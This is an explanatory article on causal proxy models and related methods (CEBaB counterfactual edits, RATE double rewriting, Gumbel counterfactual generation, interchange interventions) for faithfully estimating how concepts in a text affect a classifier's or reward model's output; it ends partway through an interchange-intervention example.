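# Causal proxy models and whether they explain a neural network faithfully

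## What a causal proxy model is meant to explain

A causal proxy model is a neural network trained to imitate another neural network, both on ordinary inputs and on inputs in which one feature has changed. Researchers use it to estimate how the original network's output would respond to such a change. The method belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to explain the outputs of systems too large and complex to understand by inspection. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced it in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) for networks that classify text, and tested it on restaurant reviews.

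One real review in the causal proxy model paper's data reads, "The food was average, but the service was terrible." A sentiment classifier is a network that takes in a review and outputs a probability for each rating from one to five stars. Suppose that, for this review, it puts most of the probability on one and two stars. The restaurant's owner might want to know how much of that low rating comes from the service. A natural way to frame this is to ask what the classifier would have output if the service had been good.

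### Concepts and where a text comes from

The classifier in this example is the explained model, N for short. Its training is over, and its weights stay fixed while a concept changes. A concept is a feature of a text that people can name and that takes a small set of values. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses four concepts for restaurant reviews: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each can be positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means that the review gives no opinion on it. Wu and colleagues kept this scheme.

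Human readers assign the values, and they don't always agree. Of the five people who judged the food in the review above, three took "average" as negative, one took it as positive and one could not tell. Still, a concept suits the owner's question better than a word does, because deleting "terrible" leaves a broken sentence and diners can complain about a waiter in many other words.

Defining "if the service had been good" requires an account of how the review came about. Wu and colleagues use a simple causal picture with two background variables, U and V. U stands for the circumstances, such as the particular diner, restaurant and evening, and sets the values of the concepts. V stands for everything about the writing, such as the diner's vocabulary and taste for long sentences. The concepts and V together produce the text, which is the input to N.

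The picture rests on the strong assumption that the circumstances affect the text only through the listed concepts. If the meal was overpriced and the diner wrote about that, then in a picture with four concepts the price can only go in V, among the matters of style.

In this picture, the true counterfactual of a review x, denoted x*, is the text the diner would have written if the service had been good and U and V had stayed the same. It might be "The food was average, but the service was excellent." It might equally be a different sentence, since a diner with nothing to complain about may not use "but". Swapping one adjective in x therefore gives only a guess at x*, though often a decent one.

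"Everything else the same" also needs care when one concept influences another. If the rude waiter soured the mood of the whole room, better service would also have improved the ambiance, and x* should reflect that. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that a counterfactual keeps every background variable at its original value, changes the one concept, and lets that change affect whatever the concept causes. In the causal graph for restaurant reviews, no arrow runs from service to ambiance, so only the service changes.

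### The effect on one review and the effect on average

With x* defined, the effect of the service on N's output for this review is a subtraction. Its name is the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE:

ICaCE = N(x*) − N(x)

N outputs a list of five probabilities, so the effect is a list of five differences. Some invented numbers show how it works.

| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
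| N(x), service terrible | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| N(x*), service good | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| ICaCE | −0.27 | −0.33 | +0.30 | +0.24 | +0.06 |

The differences sum to zero because any probability that leaves one rating moves to another. Weighting each rating by its probability gives an average of 2.01 stars for the original and 3.24 for the counterfactual, an effect of 1.23 stars. This tells the owner that good service would have raised N's rating of this review by about one and a quarter stars, and that the mediocre food would have kept it from going much higher.

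Published definitions differ in what they hold fixed. Abraham and colleagues fix only the circumstances U, so their ICaCE averages N's output over all the ways the diner might have worded the counterfactual review. Toker and colleagues fix every background variable, so there is only one counterfactual text and no averaging is needed. The formula above uses this stricter definition.

A regulator or a developer may care less about one review than about N's general habits. For that purpose Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, had already defined a population average, originally for image classifiers:

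CaCE = E[N(X) | do(service = good)] − E[N(X) | do(service = bad)]

E is the average over texts. The "do" marks an intervention that sets the service to good on every occasion, rather than selecting the occasions on which it happened to be good. Each dining occasion therefore contributes two texts, one for each kind of service, and at least one of them is counterfactual. Suppose there were only three occasions, on which good service would raise N's rating by 1.23, 0.40 and 1.97 stars. The CaCE would be 1.20, which is close to the effect on the first occasion but far from the effects on the other two. This is one reason to want individual effects as well. Abraham and colleagues make the individual effect their main target because, they argue, the practical question is usually why a model gave this output for this input.

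The behaviour to be explained is the network's, which can differ from people's. Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language network, to predict star ratings, and then compared its outputs on pairs of reviews that differed in one concept. Changing the service from negative to positive raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.42 stars on average, but raised the ratings that people gave by only 0.98. For food the two figures were close, at 1.90 and 1.84. Abraham and colleagues describe the network's effects as well aligned with the human ones, which is fair for food but rather generous for service. A faithful explanation of this classifier should report something near 1.42 for service, even if 0.98 is the more sensible response.

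### Why nobody can simply read the effect off

N is a fixed program that anyone with access can run on any text, but the effect is hard to find because of the earlier step, from concepts to text. Goyal and colleagues draw this contrast for images. The step from image to output is fully known because it is the classifier itself, while the step from concepts to image is a process in the world that nobody can write down. Given x*, computing N(x*) would take a fraction of a second, but nobody has x*, because the diner had only one evening, with terrible service, and wrote one review of it.

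This is a case of what Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the fundamental problem of causal inference. The effect of a treatment on a unit is the difference between the unit's outcome with the treatment and its outcome without it, and no one can observe both. In Holland's example, a fourth grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. The child's test score at the end shows only the outcome under the programme the child took.

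Holland contrasts this with a light switch. Most people would say they know what the switch does, because they can flick it on and off and watch. They are assuming that the response does not depend on when they test it, and that an earlier flick does not affect a later one. A network with frozen weights meets both conditions about as well as anything can, so N is like a light switch when considered as a device that maps texts to ratings. The dining occasion is more like the school year, and the owner's question concerns both N and the dining occasion.

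Holland describes two ways around the problem. A scientist can assume that two units, or one unit at two times, are alike in every respect that matters, and then compare them. A statistician can estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on an individual unit, provided that how units came to receive the treatment allows a fair comparison. Both methods depend on assumptions that the data cannot fully test.

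For some concepts, people dispute whether the question has an answer. Holland held that schooling can cause a student's test score but that race and gender cannot, because a cause must be something that the same unit could have either undergone or not. Toker and colleagues nevertheless measure how a classifier of job applications responds to a change in the applicant's race. They can do this because they specified the process that generates the applications, so "the same applicant, of another race" has a definite meaning in that process. Restaurant service is an easier case, because the same diner could clearly have had a better waiter.

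### Why a correlation will not do

Restaurants with good waiters tend to have good cooks. If we skip counterfactuals and compare N's average rating for existing reviews that praise the service with its average for those that complain about it, the difference mixes the effect of the service with the effect of the food.

An experiment where the true effect is known shows how badly this can mislead. Goyal and colleagues made images that each contained a single bar, horizontal or vertical, red or green, and trained a network to tell the two orientations apart. In one version of the data, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green. Because they had drawn the images themselves, they could recolour a bar and change nothing else, which gave them true counterfactuals. Recolouring the bars did not change the network's predictions, so the causal effect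 of colour was zero.

If there are equal numbers of bars in each orientation, nine in ten green bars are vertical, so a network that classifies them correctly outputs "vertical" for 90 per cent of green bars and 10 per cent of red ones. The shortcut therefore yields a difference of 0.8 for colour, even though colour has no influence on the network. More sophisticated methods can fail in the same way. Goyal and colleagues also ran TCAV, an established technique that finds a direction in the network's internal values associated with a concept and measures how sensitive the output is to movement along it. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. They suggest that the strong correlation between colour and orientation caused this misleading score.

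### What the proxy adds

A causal proxy model, P for short, takes the place of the missing text at the moment of explanation. It needs two things: the original review x and the name of the change, here "service to good". From these P produces a guess at N(x*), the output that N would give for a text that nobody has. Subtracting N(x) gives the estimated effect:

estimated ICaCE = P(x, service → good) − N(x)

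P takes the original review and the requested change and outputs five probabilities, without generating the counterfactual review. Training P does require counterfactual texts. True ones are unavailable, so Wu and colleagues use approximate ones, such as reviews that people have edited for the purpose. After training, a user can ask about a new review without finding or writing a counterfactual version of it.

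The obvious alternative is to have a large language model rewrite the review so that it describes good service, then run N on the result. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, found that this works very well but takes a lot of computation for every explanation. They also point out that each explained model needs its own proxy, whereas a rewritten review can be used with any number of models.

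Another advantage of rewriting is that the answer comes from N itself, run on a text that anyone can read and object to. With a proxy, the answer comes from a second network, and the user has to trust that it learned the right thing.

### What "faithful" can mean

Researchers generally call an explanation faithful when it represents the model accurately, and plausible when people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that someone will reoffend. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and will misrepresent it on some input.

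Researchers share the term "faithfulness" but disagree on how to test for it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The criteria they study apply to explanations that score or select parts of an input. One checks whether the selected words are enough to preserve the prediction, and another checks whether removing them changes it. In a review that calls the service both "terrible" and "appalling", either word may be enough for a low rating, so deleting only one may change very little. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves choices open, including what an explanation claims about the model. For a causal proxy, that claim can vary considerably in strength.

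The most direct claim is that an explanation is faithful about effects, meaning that it correctly predicts how N's output would change if a concept changed. With the invented numbers for the review above, P would have to predict a rise of about 1.23 stars, spread over the five ratings as in the table.

A weaker requirement is that an explanation rank the effects correctly. Gat and colleagues call an explanation order-faithful if it places one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect on N. Their example is someone checking whether gender moves a hiring model's output more than experience does, for whom the sizes of the effects may not matter. If the true effects of food, service and noise are 1.9, 1.4 and 0.7 stars, an explanation that scores them 50, 20 and 3 is order-faithful, though its scores are useless as estimates of stars. Gat and colleagues treat order-faithfulness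 as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Exact estimates always preserve the true order, but close ones can reverse it, as when effects of 1.20 and 1.23 are estimated as 1.22 and 1.21.

The most ambitious claim is that an explanation is faithful about mechanism, meaning that it correctly describes the internal steps by which N produces its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish this "explanatory" faithfulness from the "behavioural" kind, which requires only the same outputs. An explanation passes their test for explanatory faithfulness if the intermediate values it implies at each layer match those the model computes.

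Getting the effects right could establish the claim about mechanism under what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They say much of the literature takes this assumption for granted, but they do not endorse it. Taken literally, it is false. For example, one program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another can compute n(n + 1)/2. Both give the same result for every n, so any change to n has the same effect on both results, but the programs go through different steps.

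Agreement about effects still gives some information about N's internals. If N's output changes when only the service changes, some part of N must respond to how the text describes the service. Agreement doesn't show which part responds or what N does with the result.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a parallel argument about networks that scientists train to predict natural phenomena. Such a network can predict its target's outcomes perfectly without working as the target does, so evidence that the two share structure has to come from something other than predictive accuracy. The same reasoning applies when P is the predictor and N is the target, but here investigators have the advantage that they can inspect and experiment on all of N's internal values.

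In the founding paper, Wu and colleagues start from the standard that an explanation should show the causal role of a model's internal representations, which concerns mechanism. But they mainly measure effects, using the distance between P's estimated effects and the changes in N's output. The evidence on causal proxies therefore has to address separately whether P estimates those changes correctly and whether it shows how N works.

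## Where the counterfactual pairs come from and how they go wrong

A proxy learns how N responds to a change of concept from pairs of texts, each made up of an original review x and an approximate counterfactual x~, which stands in for the review the diner would have written if the concept had been different. Wu and colleagues trained proxies on pairs in which a person had edited x to produce x~, and on pairs in which x~ was a separate review with suitable labels. They also had the language model GPT-3 write counterfactual reviews. They used these only for a rival method of explanation, but suggested that such a model could share the work of the human editors.

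### Edited, matched and machine-written reviews

The edited reviews come from CEBaB. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to edit them. Each worker received a review and a goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative or removing any opinion of the service, and had to keep everything else the same. Given the review "The food was average, but the service was terrible" and the goal of making the opinion of the food positive, a worker changed "average" to "above average" and left the rest alone. Edits like this brought the collection to 15,089 texts.

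Five workers then labelled every text for each of the four concepts, and five rated it from one to five stars. For 99 per cent of the edits, at least three of the five labellers chose the value the editor intended. In 176 cases, two workers edited the same review towards the same goal, and their versions usually received ratings within a star of each other.

The 99 per cent figure shows that the food became negative when it was supposed to, but not that everything else stayed the same. The labels for the other three concepts provide a partial check for unintended changes, but nothing checks the rest of the text. Some edits were also heavy. The distances between originals and edits, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing shared), cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, and an edit at 0.77 replaces most of the review.

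Wu and colleagues formed 19,684 pairs from the training portion of these texts. They used each pair in both directions, so an edited text also serves as an original, with the text it came from as its counterfactual.

Few data sets contain human edits, but many collections of reviews come with ratings for separate concepts. With these ratings, researchers can make pairs without human edits by matching a review to another in the training set that has the same label on every concept except the one to be changed. Wu and colleagues got 74,574 pairs this way from 1,755 reviews, or about 42 for each review.

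To match the review above with the service changed to good, the rule requires a text with negative food, good service, and no opinion on the ambiance or the noise. The original called the food "average", which most labellers took as negative. Another text in CEBaB appears to fit. It opens with "Food was disgusting and very unreasonable!!!!!!" and goes on to praise the "very friendly staff". People gave both reviews two stars, so taken at face value, the pair puts the effect of good service at zero. More likely, the food went from average to disgusting while the label stayed "negative", and the worse food cancelled out the better service.

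Language models can write x~ cheaply. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, told GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews with the opposite sentiment and change nothing else. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice each cost about $60, or roughly a tenth of a cent per text, while CEBaB's editors earned 25 cents per text. In one original, the reviewer calls the film the worst and writes, "I gave this movie a 2 instead of a 1". The rewrite calls the film the best but keeps the score of 2.

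### Pair error

For a given network N, the pair error is the gap between N's output on the approximate counterfactual and its output on the true one:

pair error = N(x~) − N(x*)

The difference that a pair displays is therefore the true effect plus the pair error:

N(x~) − N(x) = ICaCE + pair error

In the invented example from the previous section, N gives the true counterfactual 3.24 stars, and the true effect is 1.23. Suppose an editor writes that the service was the best in the city, and N gives this version 3.64 stars. The pair error is then 0.40, and the effect computed from the pair is 1.63.

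The error depends on the network as well as on the texts. A corrected typo may add a lot to the error, but only if N is sensitive to spelling. Nobody can compute the error for a real review, because that would require x*, but investigators can look at pairs to see what went wrong.

Some edits fail to produce the intended label, as one in a hundred did in CEBaB. An edit can also fail because the text doesn't express the concept being edited. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, and then to change it back. After both edits, the question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They therefore checked samples by eye and used only data sets in which the concept was consistently well defined.

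An edit that successfully changes the intended concept can also change other parts of the text. One CEBaB review reads, "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant." A worker asked to add a complaint about noise changed it to "At the heart of it, this is an extremely loud restaurant." All five labellers agreed that the noise was now negative, so the edit was perfect according to the labels. But the edit also removed the remark about the hotel, and "extremely" made the complaint a strong one. The rating people gave it fell from three stars to one, whereas the same label change moves the rating by about half a star on average in CEBaB.

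A stranger pair is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" According to the majority labels, only the ambiance changed, from negative to unknown, yet the rating went from one star to five.

Matched reviews have these problems and more, because a different person wrote the partner after a different meal. The six exclamation marks in the "disgusting" review reflect its author's style, and "unreasonable" may well refer to the price, which CEBaB does not label. Differences in style might average out over 42 partners if style is unrelated to service. But if restaurants with good waiters also charge more, partners with good service would contain more complaints about the bill, and averaging over more partners would not remove that difference.

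### When the other concepts should move too

Human editors try to keep the other concepts constant, and the matching rule is meant to do the same. Whether this is right depends on how the concepts influence each other.

If a restaurant's budget pays for both its cooks and its waiters, the budget is a confounder, a common cause of the concept under study (service) and of something else that affects the rating (food). It makes good service and good food go together, so holding the food fixed is right in this case.

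A mediator lies on the path from the changed concept to the outcome. For example, ambiance is a mediator for service if the waiter affects the mood of the room. The total effect of service includes its effect through ambiance. The direct effect is the effect of improving the service while keeping the ambiance the same.

If better service would raise N's rating by 1.2 stars directly and by another 0.5 through the ambiance, the total effect is 1.7 stars, but a pair with matching ambiance shows only 1.2. Since x* would include the better ambiance, this pair has an error of −0.5 even though the editor followed the instructions exactly. The film review with its leftover score has the same fault, because someone who thought it the best film would not have given it a 2.

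CEBaB's causal graph assumes that no concept influences another, so each concept's total effect equals its direct effect. The labels are not enough to determine whether this assumption holds for real restaurants. If service and ambiance are correlated, the reason may be that both depend on the restaurant's budget, in which case a counterfactual change to service should leave ambiance fixed. It may instead be that waiters affect the ambiance, in which case ambiance should be allowed to change too.

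Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, measured both effects on fictional people. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open language model, write census entries that listed each person's attributes in a fixed order, with marital status, number of children and occupation between sex and income. They measured the direct effect of sex on income in the 114 usable entries by switching the sex, keeping every other attribute before income, and having the model write the income again. For the total effect, they let the model rewrite everything after the sex, so that a change in occupation, for example, could also change the income.

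By either measure, most of the men would have earned the same or less if they had been women, and most of the women would have earned the same or more if they had been men. The total effects varied more from person to person. Men and women had equal median incomes in the original entries, so comparing medians would not have revealed these effects.

### Rewriting twice

A language model's off-target changes tend to be the same ones again and again, and Reber and colleagues built a correction on that. They study reward models, which are networks that score a response to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train language models towards the responses that people prefer. The score R(y) of a response y plays the part of N's output. The concept is an attribute W, such as positive sentiment, that a response either has (W = 1) or lacks (W = 0). Let Re(y, w) be the language model's rewrite of y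 to give W the value w, and let y(w) be the true counterfactual. Leaving out the prompt, which stays the same, the rewrite error is:

ε = R(Re(y, w)) − R(y(w))

This is the pair error with a reward model in the place of N.

Reber and colleagues tested whether a reward model scores a film review differently if it starts with a vowel, which should not matter. They deliberately filled one review with typos, so that it began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". It scored −7.6. When they asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant, GPT-4o cut the opening to "Great to see" but also corrected every typo, and the result scored −5.6. Comparing this rewrite with the original suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to start with a vowel again. This produced "It was great to see", without typos, which also scored −5.6.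 The two rewrites differ only in how they begin, so comparing them puts the effect of the vowel at zero.

That comparison is the whole of RATE, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. It goes as follows.

1. Label each response in a data set as having the attribute or lacking it.
2. Have a language model rewrite each response to the opposite value, and then rewrite the result back.
3. For a response that has the attribute, compute R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)). For one that lacks it, compute R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).
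4. Average the first kind of difference to estimate the effect among responses that have the attribute, and the second kind to estimate the effect among those that lack it. Weight the two averages by the number of responses in each group to get the overall effect.

The original's own score never enters the calculation.

The proof that this works divides everything about a response into three parts. There is the attribute W. There are features Z that the rewriter never touches, such as the topic and the language. And there are features ξ that it may touch, such as grammar and typos. The first assumption is that a rewrite replaces ξ with a random draw from a distribution that is the same whichever way the rewriter is changing W. The second is that the reward is a sum of two terms, one for W and Z and one for ξ:

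R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ)

Take a response that has the attribute. Its first rewrite lacks the attribute and has some new features ξ′. The second rewrite has the attribute and features ξ″. The difference between their scores is:

R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z) + R₂(ξ″) − R₂(ξ′)

The first two terms make up the true effect. Because ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, R₂(ξ″) and R₂(ξ′) are equal on average, and the last two terms cancel. With a single rewrite, the original's own ξ would replace ξ″. That ξ comes from the distribution of the data, typos included, so the last two terms would not cancel. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, for a random sample of responses and a bounded reward, RATE is right on average and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. They present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can work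 at all.

The full vowel experiment added typos to a growing share of the words, but only in film reviews that started with a vowel. It compared RATE with two simpler estimates. One was the difference between the two groups' average scores, and the other compared each original with a single rewrite. Both fell further below zero as the typos increased, while RATE stayed near zero. This is convincing, though the design suits the method because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it is changing the first letter, as the first assumption requires.

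A second experiment used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and tested whether longer film reviews made it more positive, which they should not. The researchers drew a series of samples of about 9,000 reviews. In the first, half of the positive reviews were long. In the last, all of the positive reviews were long and all of the negative ones were short. The simple difference in averages rose steeply from the first sample to the last. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but fell gradually below it, and the RATE estimate did not change. The second rewrite therefore made less difference here than it did with the typos.

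The third test measured the effect of helpfulness on a reward model's scores for 5,148 responses, while increasing the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The true effect was unknown, but it should not have depended on the mix of responses. RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant and the single-rewrite estimate was slightly less stable, while the difference in average scores rose.

For leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the difference in averages did, and larger effects of sentiment. One of these models was meant to correct another's bias towards long responses. RATE's estimates indicate that the correction was smaller than it had seemed, because much of the apparent bias came from the evaluation data.

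### Where the cancellation stops

The first assumption fails when changing a concept one way introduces different errors from changing it back. Removing an opinion, which changes a CEBaB concept to "unknown", one of its three values, is a clear case. Suppose a review complains that the waiter spilled soup on the diner's coat. The first rewrite deletes that sentence. The second has to restore a negative opinion of the service from text that no longer mentions the soup, so it might just add that the service was poor. RATE would then measure the effect of this blander complaint instead of the original one.

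The proof also assumes that the two rewrites are independent draws. A rewriter that removed half the remaining typos on each pass would violate this assumption. It would turn eight typos into four and then two, so the two rewrites would still differ in spelling.

The second assumption, additivity, fits poorly with a classifier that outputs probabilities. If typos lower the probability of five stars from 0.50 to 0.30 in a favourable review, they cannot also lower a probability of 0.05 by 0.20. Reber and colleagues offer a practical test, which is to deliberately add a correlation to the data, as they did with the typos, and check whether the estimate changes. Passing the test is reassuring only about the off-target feature that was tested.

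Even when both assumptions hold, the errors cancel only on average, not in each response. The table gives three cases from the paper. The scores in the first row come from a different reward model than those in the other two rows and are on a different scale.

| Response | Attribute | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
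| Film review full of typos | Starts with a vowel | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Question about "task rabbit" | Positive sentiment | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.094 | +0.031 | +0.014 |
| Answer about a fish soup | Positive sentiment | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.051 | +0.002 | +0.052 |

In the second row, the original was a question about what the user meant by "task rabbit". When told to make it more positive, GPT-4o replaced the question with a cheerful explanation of the service of that name. The second rewrite was still an explanation, so comparing the two rewrites leaves out most of the benefit of giving an explanation instead of a question.

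The third row is a weaker example. The data set labeled the original as negative, although it called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. The first rewrite made the soup "wonderful" and the second made it "disappointing". The figure of 0.052 therefore measures the distance between praise and a complaint, even though the original was not a complaint.

In principle, one could rewrite the same response many times and average the results. The proof covers this case because it holds the response fixed and averages over the rewriter's random choices. RATE as published rewrites each response only once in each direction and relies on thousands of responses to average out the variation between rewrites. A causal proxy trains on individual pairs, and RATE does not identify which pairs are bad.

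### Holding the sampler's noise fixed

RATE works with whatever the rewriter produces. Other research tries to generate true counterfactuals, at least for texts that a language model wrote.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every possible token, and a sampler picks one at random. The Gumbel-max trick keeps the randomness separate from the probabilities. The sampler draws a random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the largest sum. This selects each token with exactly the probability the network gave it. All the randomness in the text now comes from these numbers, which play the same role as the background variable V, the diner's way of writing. Running the model again with the same numbers and one thing changed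 gives a structural counterfactual of the text.

Chatzi and colleagues implemented this by saving the state of the random number generator. Llama 3 had written a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and ends up alone and full of regret. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue. With fresh random numbers, the story diverged after a few words. With the original numbers, it matched the original almost word for word until the captain sighted the island. Then Maeve wished for a lost love and got him back, so the new name had changed the ending even though it should not matter to the plot. In a test on 2,000 questions, they replaced a random token in each answer and regenerated the rest. For both language models they tried, the new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the random numbers.

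In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) start from a text and draw random numbers that could have produced it, so they don't need the saved numbers. They require the token at each position to have had the largest sum of logit and random number. They then feed the same numbers to a modified version of the model. Any difference between the two texts comes from the modification, so comparing them measures the modification's off-target effects.

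They applied it to several standard techniques, including one that edits a single fact. After an edit that moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, continuations of random Wikipedia sentences should have stayed the same. They differed from the originals by 10 to 15 per cent in edit distance, even though this technique was the most precise of those tested. The edit also often failed on 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, as 45.4 per cent of the counterfactuals still had it there.

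Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from a Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to a Pope Hadrian in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues treat such changes as flaws in the edit because they wanted only the location to change. But if the Louvre were in Rome, a pope might well have founded it. Holding the noise fixed does not determine whether the new founder is an off-target change or a consequence of the new location.

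In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) objects that the researchers choose the noise and that it is not part of the language model. A ten-sided die can illustrate one of his examples. Suppose a model answers yes to prompt A with probability 0.3 and to prompt B with probability 0.5. In one design, rolls of 1 to 3 give yes for A and rolls of 1 to 5 give yes for B, so if the model answered yes to A, it would certainly have answered yes to B. In another design, 1 to 3 still give yes for A, but 6 to 10 give yes for B, so if the model answered yes to A, it would certainly have answered no to B. Both designs have the right probabilities, so they can't be distinguished using the model's outputs.

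The Gumbel design is consistent with the first of these. It switches from the token it originally picked to another only if the other's probability has risen relative to the original's, a property called counterfactual stability. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out a related bias, that these token-level counterfactuals always make the originally observed token more probable.

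Beckers proposes treating the sampling as truly random and running the model again on the new prompt. This works for any model, including those whose samplers only the company can access. He regards closeness to the original text as an extra requirement that suits some purposes but hinders others, such as searching for a small change to the prompt that produces a very different answer.

Counterfactual pairs are useful largely because the two texts are close. A fresh run is rather like asking another diner for a review, and it brings back the differences in style that make matched reviews poor pairs. That is a good reason to fix the noise, but x* then depends partly on a convention, as both teams acknowledge. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel design by pointing to its long use in models of human choice.

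Each number is also tied to a position in the text. If the counterfactual has an extra word early on, every later number is paired with a different word than before, and the two texts can diverge for no substantive reason.

Restaurant reviews raise a further difficulty because people wrote them. Researchers can still infer random numbers that would have led a language model to produce a given review, then rerun the model using them with the service changed. The result is what the model, rather than the diner, would have written. Chatzi and colleagues warn that a model's counterfactuals may not match how people understand the world.

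## How the proxy is trained and read

P starts with the same architecture and weights as N, and training changes only P's weights. Wu and colleagues built proxies this way for four classifiers that rate restaurant reviews. Three are 12-layer transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2), and the fourth is an LSTM, an older kind of network.

The training step described next uses one human-edited pair from the training data. The original x is "Great food, poor and very snobbish service", and the approximate counterfactual x~, which changes service to good, is "Great food, very good service".

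1. Run N on x and on x~, and record both outputs.
2. Run P on x, and compare its output with N(x).
3. Run P on x again with a signal that stands for "service to good", and compare its output with N(x~).
4. Adjust P's weights to reduce both gaps.

In the third step, P receives the original review and the signal, but not the text of the edited review x~. From these it has to reproduce N's output for x~. The two versions of the method use different signals.

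### The two losses

Both comparisons use a smoothed cross-entropy. N computes a raw score z, or logit, for each of the five ratings. The usual way to get probabilities is to exponentiate the logits and divide each result by their sum. The smoothed version first divides every logit by a temperature T:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Wu and colleagues set T to 2. This has the same effect as taking the square root of each ordinary probability and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. With invented numbers for the edited review:

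| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(x~) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| N(x~), smoothed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Smoothing raises the small probabilities, so P has to match N on the unlikely ratings as well as on the top one. If p_k is P's smoothed probability for rating k, the loss is:

CE(N, P) = −Σ_k q_k log p_k

The loss is smallest when P's probabilities equal N(x~). Suppose N gives the original review probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05. At the start of training, P has not yet learned to use the signal, so its output in step 3 is close to these numbers and the loss is about 1.74. Matching N(x~) exactly would lower the loss to 1.34. It can't reach zero because N(x~) is spread over several ratings.

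The full objective has two parts:

mimic loss = CE(N(x), P(x))

counterfactual loss = CE(N(x~), P(x, service → good))

Wu and colleagues add them up with a weight of 1 on the mimic loss and 3 on the counterfactual loss.

### A token for each change

In the input-based proxy, the signal is a new token at the end of the review. Each combination of a concept and a new value has its own token, so four concepts with three values each require 12 tokens. The network represents every token as a list of numbers, which start out random for these 12. Training adjusts them along with the rest of P's weights, until adding the "service to good" token to a review shifts P's output about as much as the editors' changes shifted N's.

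The token specifies the new value but not the old one, so P has to use the text to determine how much should change. The same token should raise the rating of the "snobbish" review a good deal and barely affect the rating of a review that already praises the waiter.

Training runs for at most 30 passes over the data. Every 50 steps, Wu and colleagues check how well the directions of the estimated effects match those on a separate development set, and they stop after 20 checks without improvement. This procedure does not determine where inside P the token affects the computation.

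### Interchange interventions

The hidden-state proxy's signal is a change to some of P's internal values, rather than a token. P computes the new values from another review. This operation, called an interchange intervention, uses two inputs, a base and a source. It runs the network on the source and records the values of some chosen units. It then runs the network on the base, but overwrites those units with the recorded values and lets the rest of the computation produce the output.

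Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned this operation into a training method. They wanted a network to follow the steps of a known program, with particular units standing for particular variables. Their smallest example is a program that takes two truth values, a and b, and outputs "true" only if both are true. The network codes true as 1 and false as 0, and has two hidden units:

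h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b

h₂ = 0.05a + 0.50b

It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs, since the sum is 1.05 when both values are true and at most 0.55 otherwise.

h₁ is meant to stand for a, and h₂ for b. We can test this with a base where a = 0 and b = 1, and a source where a = 1 and b = 0. If h₁ stands for a, copying its value from the source into the base should make the network behave as if a and b were both true. But h₁ is 0.45 and h₂ is 0.50, so the sum is 0.95 and the network outputs "false". Each unit carries a little information about the other variable, and the sum needs these small contributions to exceed 1.

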